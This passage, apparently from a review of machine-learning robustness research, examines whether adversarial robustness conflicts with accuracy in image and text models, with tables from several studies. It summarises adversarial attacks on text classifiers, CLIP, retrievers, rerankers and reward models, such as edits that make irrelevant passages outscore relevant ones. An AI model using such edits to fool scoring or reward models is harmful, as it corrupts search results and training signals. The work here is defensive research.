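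The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Morris and colleagues require the data to have a continuous density, which excludes a feature that takes only two values. Their bound is also most informative when *ε* is small compared with the distance between classes, but the attack in the constructed problem covers that whole distance. For finite data, their guarantee may require on the order of 1/*ε*^(3*d*) examples, where *d* is the number of features, which is 10³⁰ for *ε* = 0.1 and ten features.

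Whether robustness and accuracy conflict can depend on details of the data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy in some cases of the problem it studies but not in others.

### Too robust

A perturbation can also be large enough to change the correct answer. A model that keeps its answer is then wrong, although a standard robustness test counts it as right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this *excessive invariance*. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

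Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that came with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 percent of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the model's answer differ from the original label. The researchers altered 100 digits automatically within that limit and asked people to label the results. The model gave the original label for 96 percent of these digits but agreed with the people on only 63 percent. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12 percent of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered some changes that altered how people labeled the digit, and in those cases the model's answer should have changed too.

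Ordinary test scores don't reveal this fault. In a comparison of several other models, all classified 99 percent of unaltered digits correctly. On digits altered so that people read them differently, the undefended model agreed with people 51 percent of the time and the robust ones between 8 and 27 percent. The trade-off here is between two kinds of robustness, ignoring changes that don't matter and responding to those that do. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that robust models can learn features that predict the label in the test set without defining it. For instance, the number of bright pixels doesn't define an 8, but it predicts that digit fairly well in MNIST and survives large perturbations.

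A smaller limit on the perturbation doesn't fully solve the problem. A distance separates harmless changes from harmful ones only if every input with the same correct answer as the original is nearer to it than any input with a different answer. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

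### From pixels to words

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), lists three ways to measure changes to a text: the number of replaced tokens, the number of edits of any kind, and the angle between the vectors of the original and changed texts.

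Counting edits doesn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. "The food was good" is one replacement away from "The meal was good", but also from "The food was bad", and one insertion away from "The food was not good". Because sentences with opposite labels can be a single edit apart, the theorem about separated classes gives no guarantee even for one edit. Measuring distance between sentence vectors has the same problem, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning while moving its vector only slightly.

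For text, a more suitable condition uses a list of allowed rewordings for each sentence, including the sentence itself, instead of distance. If no two sentences with different correct labels share an allowed rewording, a robust and accurate classifier exists, since it can give each rewording the label of the sentence it came from. Inexact synonyms can violate this condition. Suppose a synonym list gives "cheap" for both "inexpensive" and "tacky". Then "The decor was inexpensive" and "The decor was tacky" can both become "The decor was cheap". If the first sentence is praise and the second is criticism, any label for the shared rewording is wrong for one of them.

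Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found excessive invariance in language models too. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly swapping words for synonyms. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which succeeded if the model changed its answer, and with antonyms, which replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

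| Model | Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | With synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | With synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | With synonym swaps | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | With synonyms and antonyms | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training on synonyms made the models less responsive to antonyms, while accuracy on unaltered text changed little. In the rows with antonyms, Chen and colleagues also trained the models to move the vectors of sentences with antonyms away from the originals. This reduced both weaknesses compared with ordinary training, but it protected less against synonyms than training on synonyms alone. The absolute rates for antonyms are uncertain, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues note that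 changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" doesn't change the answer if the conclusion follows from the rest of the sentence.

### When a word cue acts as a weak feature

Suppose the word "sequel" is more common in negative film reviews than in positive ones, and many other incidental words are similarly informative. Replacing "sequel" with "follow-up" doesn't change the reviewer's verdict. Such words satisfy the assumption that Tsipras and colleagues make about weak features, because they help predict the label in ordinary data and an attacker can change them without changing the label.

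The theorem requires three other conditions. First, the reliable evidence, here the verdict expressed in the review, must sometimes point to the wrong label, for example because of labelling errors. If it never does, *p* is 1, the denominator of the bound is zero, and the theorem sets no limit on robust accuracy. Second, the cues together must predict the label better than the verdict does. Third, the attacker must be able to make the cues of a negative review look like those of a positive one, whereas swapping in a few synonyms may only remove them. When these conditions fail, a model that relies on "sequel" may still be fragile, but a better model could be both robust and accurate.

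Syntax probes can rely on word cues in the same way. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", word order and parts of speech don't determine whether "with a fork" modifies "ate" or "pizza". A probe that ignores word meaning will get some of these links wrong, so using "fork" as a cue improves its score on ordinary text. Replacing "fork" with a random noun may mislead the probe, but it may also change the correct tree. For example, "with anchovies" would modify "pizza". Robustness and accuracy conflict only if the cue changes while the correct tree stays the same.

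### Is perfect robustness incompatible with high accuracy?

In a review of known limitations, Maloyan writes that no model can keep high accuracy and also reach "perfect robustness to all admissible perturbations". Maloyan's only source for this is the paper by Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem doesn't support such a general claim.

The paper's own example contradicts the claim unless "high" means above *p*. A classifier that uses only the first feature never changes its answer under this attack, so it scores 95 percent with or without it. If *p* were 0.999, it would score 99.9 percent. Separated classes are another counterexample, because a classifier can then reach 100 percent on both standard and robust accuracy.

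The claim also depends on which changes count as "admissible", which Maloyan defines by a distance and a budget. If the budget permits adding "not" to a review, the correct answer can change, so no classifier can keep its answer after every admissible change and also be right about every altered text. This conflict comes from the choice of budget, and a classifier should change its answer when the correct answer changes. If every text has a correct answer and every admissible change preserves it, the correct classifier is perfectly robust.

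*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that for some distributions, every robust classifier must ignore useful features and therefore has lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues wrote only that the trade-off may be inevitable, and that even where a perfect classifier exists, trained models might still rely on features that an attacker can change.

### Why the theorems don't rank datasets

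The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues implies a limited model-level trade-off. On their data, once a classifier's accuracy exceeds *p*, each further gain lowers the highest robust accuracy it can reach. But the theorem compares classifiers on one distribution, so it doesn't show how drops compare across datasets.

For example, suppose a classifier scores 99 percent on the constructed data with *p* = 0.95. Its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent, so its drop is at least 80 points. Suppose a second dataset has only the reliable feature. A classifier that uses this feature loses nothing under the same attack. If *p* is 0.999 in the second dataset, the classifier scores 99.9 percent, so the higher-scoring dataset has the smaller drop. If *p* is 0.9, it scores 90 percent, so the higher-scoring dataset has the larger drop. Both patterns are consistent with the theorem.

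La Malfa and colleagues could not have predicted from clean scores alone which of the six corpora would show the largest drop in syntax scores. They would also have needed to know how much each corpus's clean score depended on cues that word substitution can change.

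## Does training text models to be robust lower their accuracy?

It can, but the loss is often small, and in several recent experiments accuracy on ordinary text rose. The result depends mainly on whether the training covers changes that matter to the task, how strong the perturbations are, and how much training data there is. Lower accuracy on ordinary text counts as a training-level trade-off only if accuracy on perturbed text rises.

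### Four ways to train for robustness

*Interval bound propagation* calculates limits on a network's output when its inputs can vary within a given range. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − 3*b* from two numbers in a word's vector. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, its output is 0.7. If each number can change by up to *ε* = 0.1, the output can change by up to 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between 0.2 and 1.2. Each later layer computes its intervals from those of the layer before, up to the scores for the possible answers. Training pushes the lowest possible score for the correct answer above the highest possible score for any wrong one. When this succeeds, no change within *ε* can alter the network's answer.

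The intervals are usually wider than they need to be. If two neurons both output *a*, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method treats the two outputs separately and puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2. The network therefore has to be robust to combinations that can't occur. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that, with text, the range around a word's vector also contains infinitely many points that correspond to no word. Words like "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors, so a wide enough range around one can include the other.

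*Adversarial training on embeddings* tests one bad point instead of the whole range. An embedding here is the vector a network gives a word before it takes the context into account. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, use this version:

1. Turn the words into embeddings and compute the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's answer is.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each number in the embeddings.
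3. Move every number by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction increases the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the moved embeddings and adjust the network to reduce it.

This gives no guarantee, since other points in the range may be worse.

*Training on altered text* changes the letters or words themselves in the training examples. The simplest version makes random edits and keeps the label. Stronger versions try many edits to each example and train on the one that most worsens the model's prediction.

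The fourth approach simplifies the input before it reaches the model. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that typing errors can turn into one another and gives the model only the group. If "bear" and "beer" share a group, a typing error that turns one into the other has no effect, but the model also can't tell the two words apart in correctly typed text. Jones and colleagues describe two aims, *stability* (a sentence and its altered versions should have few different encodings) and *fidelity* (a model that uses the encodings should still do its task well). Larger groups can improve stability but lose information, and putting all words in one group would give perfect stability but make the encodings useless.

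How much the grouping lowers accuracy depends on the task. Sorting news into politics and sport rarely requires telling "bear" from "beer", but finding a photograph to match a caption might. The grouping also protects only against the errors its designer planned for. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the method among typo-correcting defences and reports that later attacks easily broke such defences.

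### A cost in small sentiment classifiers

Some of the evidence that robust training lowers accuracy comes from La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiments on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They used interval bound propagation to train 30 small networks for each of several values of *ε*, and average accuracy on ordinary reviews fell as *ε* grew.

The networks didn't become reliably better at negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm in return. On sentences built from templates, one type of network fell from 47 percent to 28–29 percent on mixed sentiment, while another rose from 38 percent to 47–50 percent on negation. The second type's sarcasm score at the smaller *ε* had a standard deviation of 40 points across training runs. Guessing between two labels would get about half right, so most of these networks couldn't do the task with or without the robustness method.

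Interval bound propagation was also unlikely to help with negation. It protects against small changes to the vectors (here at most 0.01 in each number, in a space about 3 across), whereas negation adds a word and should reverse the answer. The results support the researchers' complaint that the usual definition of robustness covers too little of language. They are weaker evidence about how much accuracy a model loses, if any, when it handles negation well.

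A second experiment tests that cost directly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added sentences with negation to the training data of 30 networks and compared them with 30 ordinary ones:

| Training | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% | 49.2% |
| With added negation | 88.4% | 54.9% |

The loss of 2 points and gain of almost 6 meet the definition of a training-level trade-off. But the gain only took the networks from about chance to slightly above it, and the comparison networks in the same study had three layers and about 40,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than BERT.

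How the examples were added may explain part of the loss. A related experiment repeated a small set of examples in the training data. Repeating them 500 times helped none of the networks, 750 times helped some, and 1,000 times or more did harm. The training data had about 500 to 1,000 examples of each phenomenon and 112,000 ordinary ones, so at 750 repetitions the copies outnumbered the ordinary examples by at least three to one. If the negation experiment used similar proportions, the networks may have lost accuracy simply because they saw the same few sentences so often.

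La Malfa and Kwiatkowska accept that the usual kind of robustness lowers accuracy but argue that robustness to linguistic rules need not make the trade-off worse, because it doesn't require a model to treat all nearby vectors alike. They found that BERT, which benefits from pretraining on large amounts of text, matched the small networks' 90 percent on SST-2 and reached 79 percent on negation. The 2-point loss may therefore be specific to small networks or to how they were trained.

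### Which changes the training covers

The clearest evidence on what causes a loss of accuracy comes from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". To classify an image, researchers compare its vector with those of the possible labels.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text part of CLIP so that an altered caption would have nearly the same vector as the original caption had before training. To alter each caption, their program tried putting a space at each of up to 50 random positions and kept the position that moved the vector most. It then tried the same number of random characters at that position and kept the one that moved the vector most.

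They ran this training with and without a rule against edits that create new English words. The rule forbids changing "bear" to "beer" but allows changing "grizzly" to "!rizzly". They measured the effect on accuracy on ImageNet, where the model sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and on AG-News, where it sorts news items into four topics. The perturbed score is accuracy on AG-News after an attacker makes the most damaging one-character edit found, which may create a new word.

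| Training of the text part | ImageNet | AG-News, clean | AG-News, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| One edit, any | 65.5 | 78.2 | 66.3 |
| One edit, no new words | 72.6 | 78.0 | 63.2 |
| Two edits, any | 53.3 | 78.0 | 67.8 |
| Two edits, no new words | 70.5 | 78.4 | 63.5 |

With one edit, the rule reduced the loss on ImageNet from 9.2 points to 2.1 and kept 18.7 of the 21.8 points gained on perturbed news. With two edits, it reduced the loss from 21.4 points to 4.2.

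Stability and fidelity probably explain this. If training gives "bear" and "beer" the same vector, the model can no longer tell the two words apart. It may need to do so when naming a photograph, but hardly ever when recognising a news topic. The rule preserves most such distinctions, but it still allows some changes of meaning, such as "grass" becoming "grads", because the dictionary that the program checks doesn't contain every word.

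A smaller trade-off remains even with the rule, but it appeared only in the largest search. When the program made one random edit instead of searching for a damaging one, the perturbed score rose by 9.9 points and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 74.7. Trying 10 candidate edits raised the perturbed score by 15.4 points, again with no loss on ImageNet. Going from 10 candidates to 50 added only another 3.3 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.2.

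### Small perturbations and little data

Adversarial training on embeddings has improved accuracy on ordinary text in past work. FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2020) perturbs embeddings during fine-tuning mainly for that purpose, and Abad Rocamora et al. credit it with improving that accuracy.

Later results for FreeLB are mixed. Cohen and colleagues compared it with their own method on two question-answering tasks, using 200 training examples for each. On SQuAD, FreeLB lowered the clean score from 58.9 to 57.0 and the score on questions with swapped words from 32.4 to 31.6. On TweetQA, it raised the clean score from 68.1 to 76.6 and the score on text with deleted letters from 51.6 to 60.6. The clean and perturbed scores moved in the same direction on each task, so neither result shows a trade-off. Their own method, which trains on variants written by a language model and picks the variant with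 the highest loss, raised all four scores, to 59.8 and 35.1 on SQuAD and to 80.8 and 65.6 on TweetQA.

Their main experiments concern fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters and freezes the rest of the network. The table gives clean accuracy for BERT with the most common such method, LoRA:

| Dataset | 5% of the data, ordinary | 5%, adversarial | All the data, ordinary | All, adversarial |
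|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (customers' requests) | 36.3 | 43.3 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| TREC (types of question) | 56.0 | 61.8 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 55.9 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84.6 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |

Across three fine-tuning methods and five amounts of data, adversarial training raised clean accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons. It lowered accuracy in three, by at most 0.24 points, and left it unchanged in one. The gains were usually larger with less data. A network trained on few examples tends to fit their accidental details, and small perturbations make those details less dependable.

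The size of the perturbation, *ε*, matters at least as much. On Banking77 with 1,000 examples, ordinary LoRA scored 66.4 percent, while adversarial training scored 72.9 percent with *ε* at 0.0001, 63.0 percent at 0.001 and 4.4 percent at 0.01. Cohen and colleagues chose 0.0001 after comparing 21 settings on this dataset and reported the best score from that comparison as their main result for it, so the gain of 6.4 points is probably too optimistic. With the same share of training data, adversarial training raised scores on the other three datasets by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

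It is less clear that the models became more robust, as opposed to simply better. With another model, DeBERTa, and a small part of Banking77, adversarial training changed accuracy by these amounts:

| Fine-tuning | Clean text | Replaced words | Deleted words | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| Whole network | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

With LoRA, the model improved on every kind of text, but it improved most on clean text, so the absolute drop from clean to altered text grew by about 5 to 6 points. Looking only at this drop would make the model seem more fragile after training. The perturbations probably helped the model learn the task from few examples, which in turn raised its scores on altered text.

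On a task about how pairs of words are related, adversarial training on embeddings hardly changed accuracy when a letter was missing (60.7 to 60.8 percent). Cohen and colleagues explain that a missing letter can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, which moves the embeddings much further than *ε*. Training that also included misspelled words raised accuracy with a missing letter to 65.1 percent. Clean accuracy went from 89.8 to 89.6 percent, well within the variation between runs.

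### Search engines and reward models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three kinds of model that score text. A *retriever* finds relevant passages in a large collection, a *reranker* puts the best of them in order, and a *reward model* rates a chatbot's answers during its training. In their editing attacks, an attacker changes an irrelevant passage or a bad answer step by step until it outscores the right one or the attack reaches 512 steps.

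The combined version of their training uses perturbed embeddings, random edits to letters and words, token swaps chosen using the gradient, and inserted text. For edits and inserted sentences, it penalises the model only if the altered text scores higher than the original. This constraint is mild because the model can still lower the score of a passage that the edit has spoiled.

| Model | Training | Clean score | Random-edit attacks that succeed | Average steps | Inserted sentences that raise the score |
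|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 57.0 | 99.7% | 63 | 31.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 57.7 | 93.5% | 163 | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 61.5 | 94.2% | 122 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Combined | 62.4 | 80.8% | 273 | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 63.3 | 93.3% | 98 | 2.3% |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.9 | 62.7% | 276 | 0.03% |

The clean score is the quality of the top ten results for the retriever and reranker, and the share of preferences the reward model gets right. All three models became harder to attack, while the clean score rose slightly for two of them and fell slightly for the third.

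These results favour the method somewhat, because Tamber and colleagues aimed for the training strength that gave the lowest loss on unaltered text. But some stronger settings did no more harm to scores on unaltered text. With the strongest training on random edits, the success rate of random-edit attacks on the reward model fell from 93.3 to 29.7 percent, while the model's score on unaltered text rose from 63.3 to 63.6. For the reranker, the success rate fell from 94.2 to 30.2 percent and the score on unaltered text rose from 61.5 to 61.8.

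A model's average score can rise even when its score on one dataset falls. The strongest perturbation of embeddings raised the retriever's average from 57.0 to 57.3 but lowered its score on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, from 51.6 to 42.5.

None of these models is fully robust, and the apparent gain in robustness depends on how hard the attacker searches. Against a retriever with the strongest training on random edits, attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time with a smaller search and 78 percent with a larger one. The experiments show that models can gain a good deal of robustness without losing accuracy, but they don't show whether gaining the rest would lower accuracy.

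### Detecting a change and ignoring it

Training on altered text helps with some perturbations more than others. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) relates this difference to a perturbation's *learnability*, or how easily a model learns to detect it.

To measure learnability, they ignored a dataset's real labels and gave each text one of two labels at random. They then altered some texts with one of the labels, for instance by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, so that the alteration was the only clue to the label. After training a model on these texts, they compared its accuracy on test texts with that label before and after altering them. The larger the difference, the better the model had learned to detect the alteration. They repeated this with different shares of altered texts, from 0.1 to 100 percent,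 and combined the results into one number.

Separately, they trained models on the real labels and unaltered text, and measured how much accuracy changed on altered text. Across four models and eight perturbations, the perturbations a model could more easily learn to detect also tended to lower its accuracy more. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 for film reviews, −0.82 for business reviews and −0.70 for pairs of questions.

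Some of this correlation probably comes from the perturbations rather than the models, since a drastic change is both easy to notice and harmful. On the film reviews, average learnability was nearly the same for all four models, so the result is weak evidence that better models are more fragile.

The more learnable a perturbation was, the more accuracy training on altered text tended to restore, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't only because there was more accuracy to restore. Part of the pattern must be arithmetic, though, because the accuracy lost and the accuracy restored are both calculated from the same score on altered text.

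Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the extra training lowered clean accuracy, but learnability suggests why it might not. A model that can tell altered text from ordinary text could learn a separate response to each, without changing how it handles ordinary text. Training that forces both versions to have the same vector prevents this. The researchers propose such training to improve robustness, and it may well do so, but the results for CLIP suggest that it lowers accuracy substantially when the two versions mean different things.

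### Is the cost larger where clean scores are higher?

If robustness were generally at odds with performance, robust training might cost most on the datasets where a model does best. The retriever and reranker offer twelve datasets for comparison:

| Dataset | Retriever, ordinary | Retriever, combined | Reranker, ordinary | Reranker, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 82.6 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
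| TREC-COVID | 75.8 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| SciFact | 74.4 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| TREC-DL 2019 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| TREC-DL 2020 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| HotpotQA | 69.7 | 69.1 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Natural Questions | 51.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| DBpedia | 42.1 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| FiQA | 40.7 | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 |
| NFCorpus | 37.6 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Touché | 31.8 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
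| Climate-FEVER | 31.3 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.3 |

The training tended to help less where the ordinary score was higher. The correlation between score and change was −0.36 for the retriever and −0.68 for the reranker. The effect is small, as an ordinary score ten points higher went with only 0.3 to 0.4 points less improvement, and for the retriever it almost disappears without Climate-FEVER. Coupling also pushes these correlations below zero, and low scores leave more room for improvement. Tamber and colleagues attacked the retriever and reranker using only queries from the two TREC-DL sets, so there are no perturbed scores for the other ten datasets.

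Abad Rocamora and colleagues report both scores for four datasets. These are the results when they classified texts with the text part of CLIP alone:

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Perturbed, before | Perturbed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 3.2 | 24.1 |
| Yelp | 59.9 | 56.7 | 29.5 | 47.5 |
| AG-News | 54.8 | 53.5 | 17.9 | 34.7 |
| IMDB | 54.0 | 51.5 | 24.9 | 44.9 |

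Here robust training lowered every clean score, by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and raised every perturbed score, by 17 to 21 points. The losses were not clearly related to the clean scores. SST-2 had the highest clean score and lost 1.4 points, while IMDB had the lowest and lost 2.5.

In a further test, they classified the same four datasets by comparing each text with images, using three CLIP models whose text and image encoders had both been trained for robustness. IMDB had the lowest clean score and the worst change for every model (−0.2, −4.3 and −2.8 points). Yelp had the highest clean score for every model, with changes of +1.1, −1.1 and −0.8 points.

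A comparison of the three models suggests the opposite, since the better models lost more clean accuracy. On a test of finding the right image for a caption, the weakest model fell from 49.1 to 48.7 percent, the next from 58.6 to 56.8, and the best from 60.6 to 56.0. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and because of computing limits, the image part of the best one was trained on smaller batches than the others.

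## Do more accurate language models hold up better on new kinds of text?

Language models that score higher on familiar text usually also score higher on new kinds of text. Their scores drop less than those of weaker models on some tests but not on others. Researchers have also found cases where the models that did best on familiar data did worst on new data, though mostly with images.

Most of this evidence concerns natural distribution shifts, where nobody edits the test sentences.

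### Plotting one score against the other

Researchers usually compare models on a scatter plot with one point per model. The horizontal axis shows the model's score on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and the vertical axis shows its score on data of a different kind. A model on the diagonal scores equally well on both. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plotted 204 image classifiers this way. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ordinary models all fell below the diagonal but lay almost exactly on one rising line.

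*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for several other shifts, using more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line.

Stretching both axes near 0 and 100 percent, where differences between scores are compressed, makes the lines straighter. Some researchers do this with log-odds (the logit scale) and others with the probit scale, which converts a score into a position on the normal curve. On the probit scale, 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2.

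Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which the probit scale produces a straight line. Two classes form round clouds of points centred on *μ* and −*μ*, with standard deviation *σ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ* then has an accuracy of Φ(*θ*·*μ* / *σ*‖*θ*‖), where Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a value. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by *α* and their spread by *γ*, and also moves the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to *θ* and barely affects the classifier. Therefore

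Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

and all such classifiers lie near the same line.

This argument fails if someone who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the shift that lowers its accuracy most. Models with equal accuracy on familiar data can then differ widely on shifted data. The six-corpus study of syntax probes kept the most damaging of several word substitutions, so a linear relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy under natural shifts may not predict how models rank in such a test.

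### Computing effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80 percent on familiar data and 75 on shifted data, while model B scores 90 and 76. B is slightly better on shifted data but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for A. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define

effective robustness = shifted score − shifted score predicted from the familiar score.

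Suppose the line for ordinary models predicts that the odds of a right answer halve on new data. A's odds on familiar data are 4 to 1, so its predicted odds are 2 to 1, or 66.7 percent accuracy. B's odds fall from 9 to 1 to a predicted 4.5 to 1, or 81.8 percent. Subtracting these predictions from the models' actual accuracies on the new data gives an effective robustness of +8.3 points for A and −5.8 points for B.

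Every model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even though the number of points it loses depends on its starting score.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, since A is worse than B on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change that a robustness method makes to a model's shifted score. In a test of real models on neighbouring video frames, they found that adversarially trained image models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but that adversarial training lowered the shifted score of one common network, ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 points.

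### A hundred question-answering models

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the corresponding test on text. They repeated the procedure used to create SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to build four new test sets from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard and scored them by F1, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a correct answer.

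On average, models lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost at most 3 points, so harder questions can't explain most of the models' losses. These are some of the results for Amazon:

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 1.13 |
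| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 1.10 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 0.99 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.97 |

Across all the models, each extra point on SQuAD was associated with 1.36 extra points on Amazon, 1.19 on Reddit, 1.02 on the New York Times and 0.92 on the new Wikipedia set. Better models therefore tended to lose fewer points on Amazon and Reddit, about the same number on the New York Times, and slightly more on the new Wikipedia set.

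However, the log-odds column, which is calculated from the published scores, reverses the order for Amazon. If F1 is treated as the share of right answers, BERT-Large's share of wrong answers rose from 7.3 to 19.2 percent, a larger proportional increase than BiDAF's, which rose from 22.8 to 43.8 percent. Which model looks more fragile again depends on the scale, but BERT-Large is clearly the better choice for Amazon reviews.

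*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to over 350 models and 15 shifted datasets. Models fine-tuned in the standard way on all of SQuAD followed the same trend, whatever their architecture. Models trained with FreeLB, the adversarial training method discussed earlier, also followed that trend, so FreeLB didn't make them more robust than their SQuAD scores predicted.

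Models prompted with few or no examples lay well above the trend. The best prompted model did about as well on the shifted sets as the best fine-tuned one, although it scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD. Effective robustness fell when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16. Fine-tuning can therefore raise scores on the familiar dataset faster than scores on the shifted ones, which looks like a trade-off in a plot even if both rise.

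### When better scores go with worse generalisation

Accuracy on familiar and shifted data can also be inversely related. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test tumour detection. The shifted images come from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Miller and colleagues had already found no linear relation between the two accuracies on this dataset. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent at the new one.

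Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals covered a narrow range, so they also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these more varied classifiers, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose and then clearly fell.

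In four of five further datasets, they found that higher accuracy on familiar data went, to some extent, with lower accuracy on shifted data. They attribute this to features that help on familiar data but mislead on shifted data, and prove that adding such a feature to a linear model lowers its error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative.

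Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases because they kept only the models that scored best on familiar data, or trained every model for the same fixed time. When Teney and colleagues filtered their own results this way, the inverse relation disappeared from the plot. But they note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all their classifiers on both kinds of hospital, so the task doesn't force a trade-off at the accuracies those classifiers reached.

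For text, they cite earlier results that showed an inverse relation on three benchmarks for *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The relation was positive for question answering, where the shifts were milder.

### Misleading cues and the examples that contradict them

Word overlap is a well-known misleading cue in natural language inference. In the training data of MNLI, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from the first. HANS, a test set built to expose this cue, includes pairs where the words overlap in this way but the second sentence doesn't follow, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". A model that relies on overlap alone gets half of HANS right.

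PAWS does the same for paraphrases, using pairs of sentences with nearly the same words in a different order. The matching dataset of familiar text is QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora. HANS and PAWS test syntax more directly than most tests of shifted text, because a model can't solve them from the words alone.

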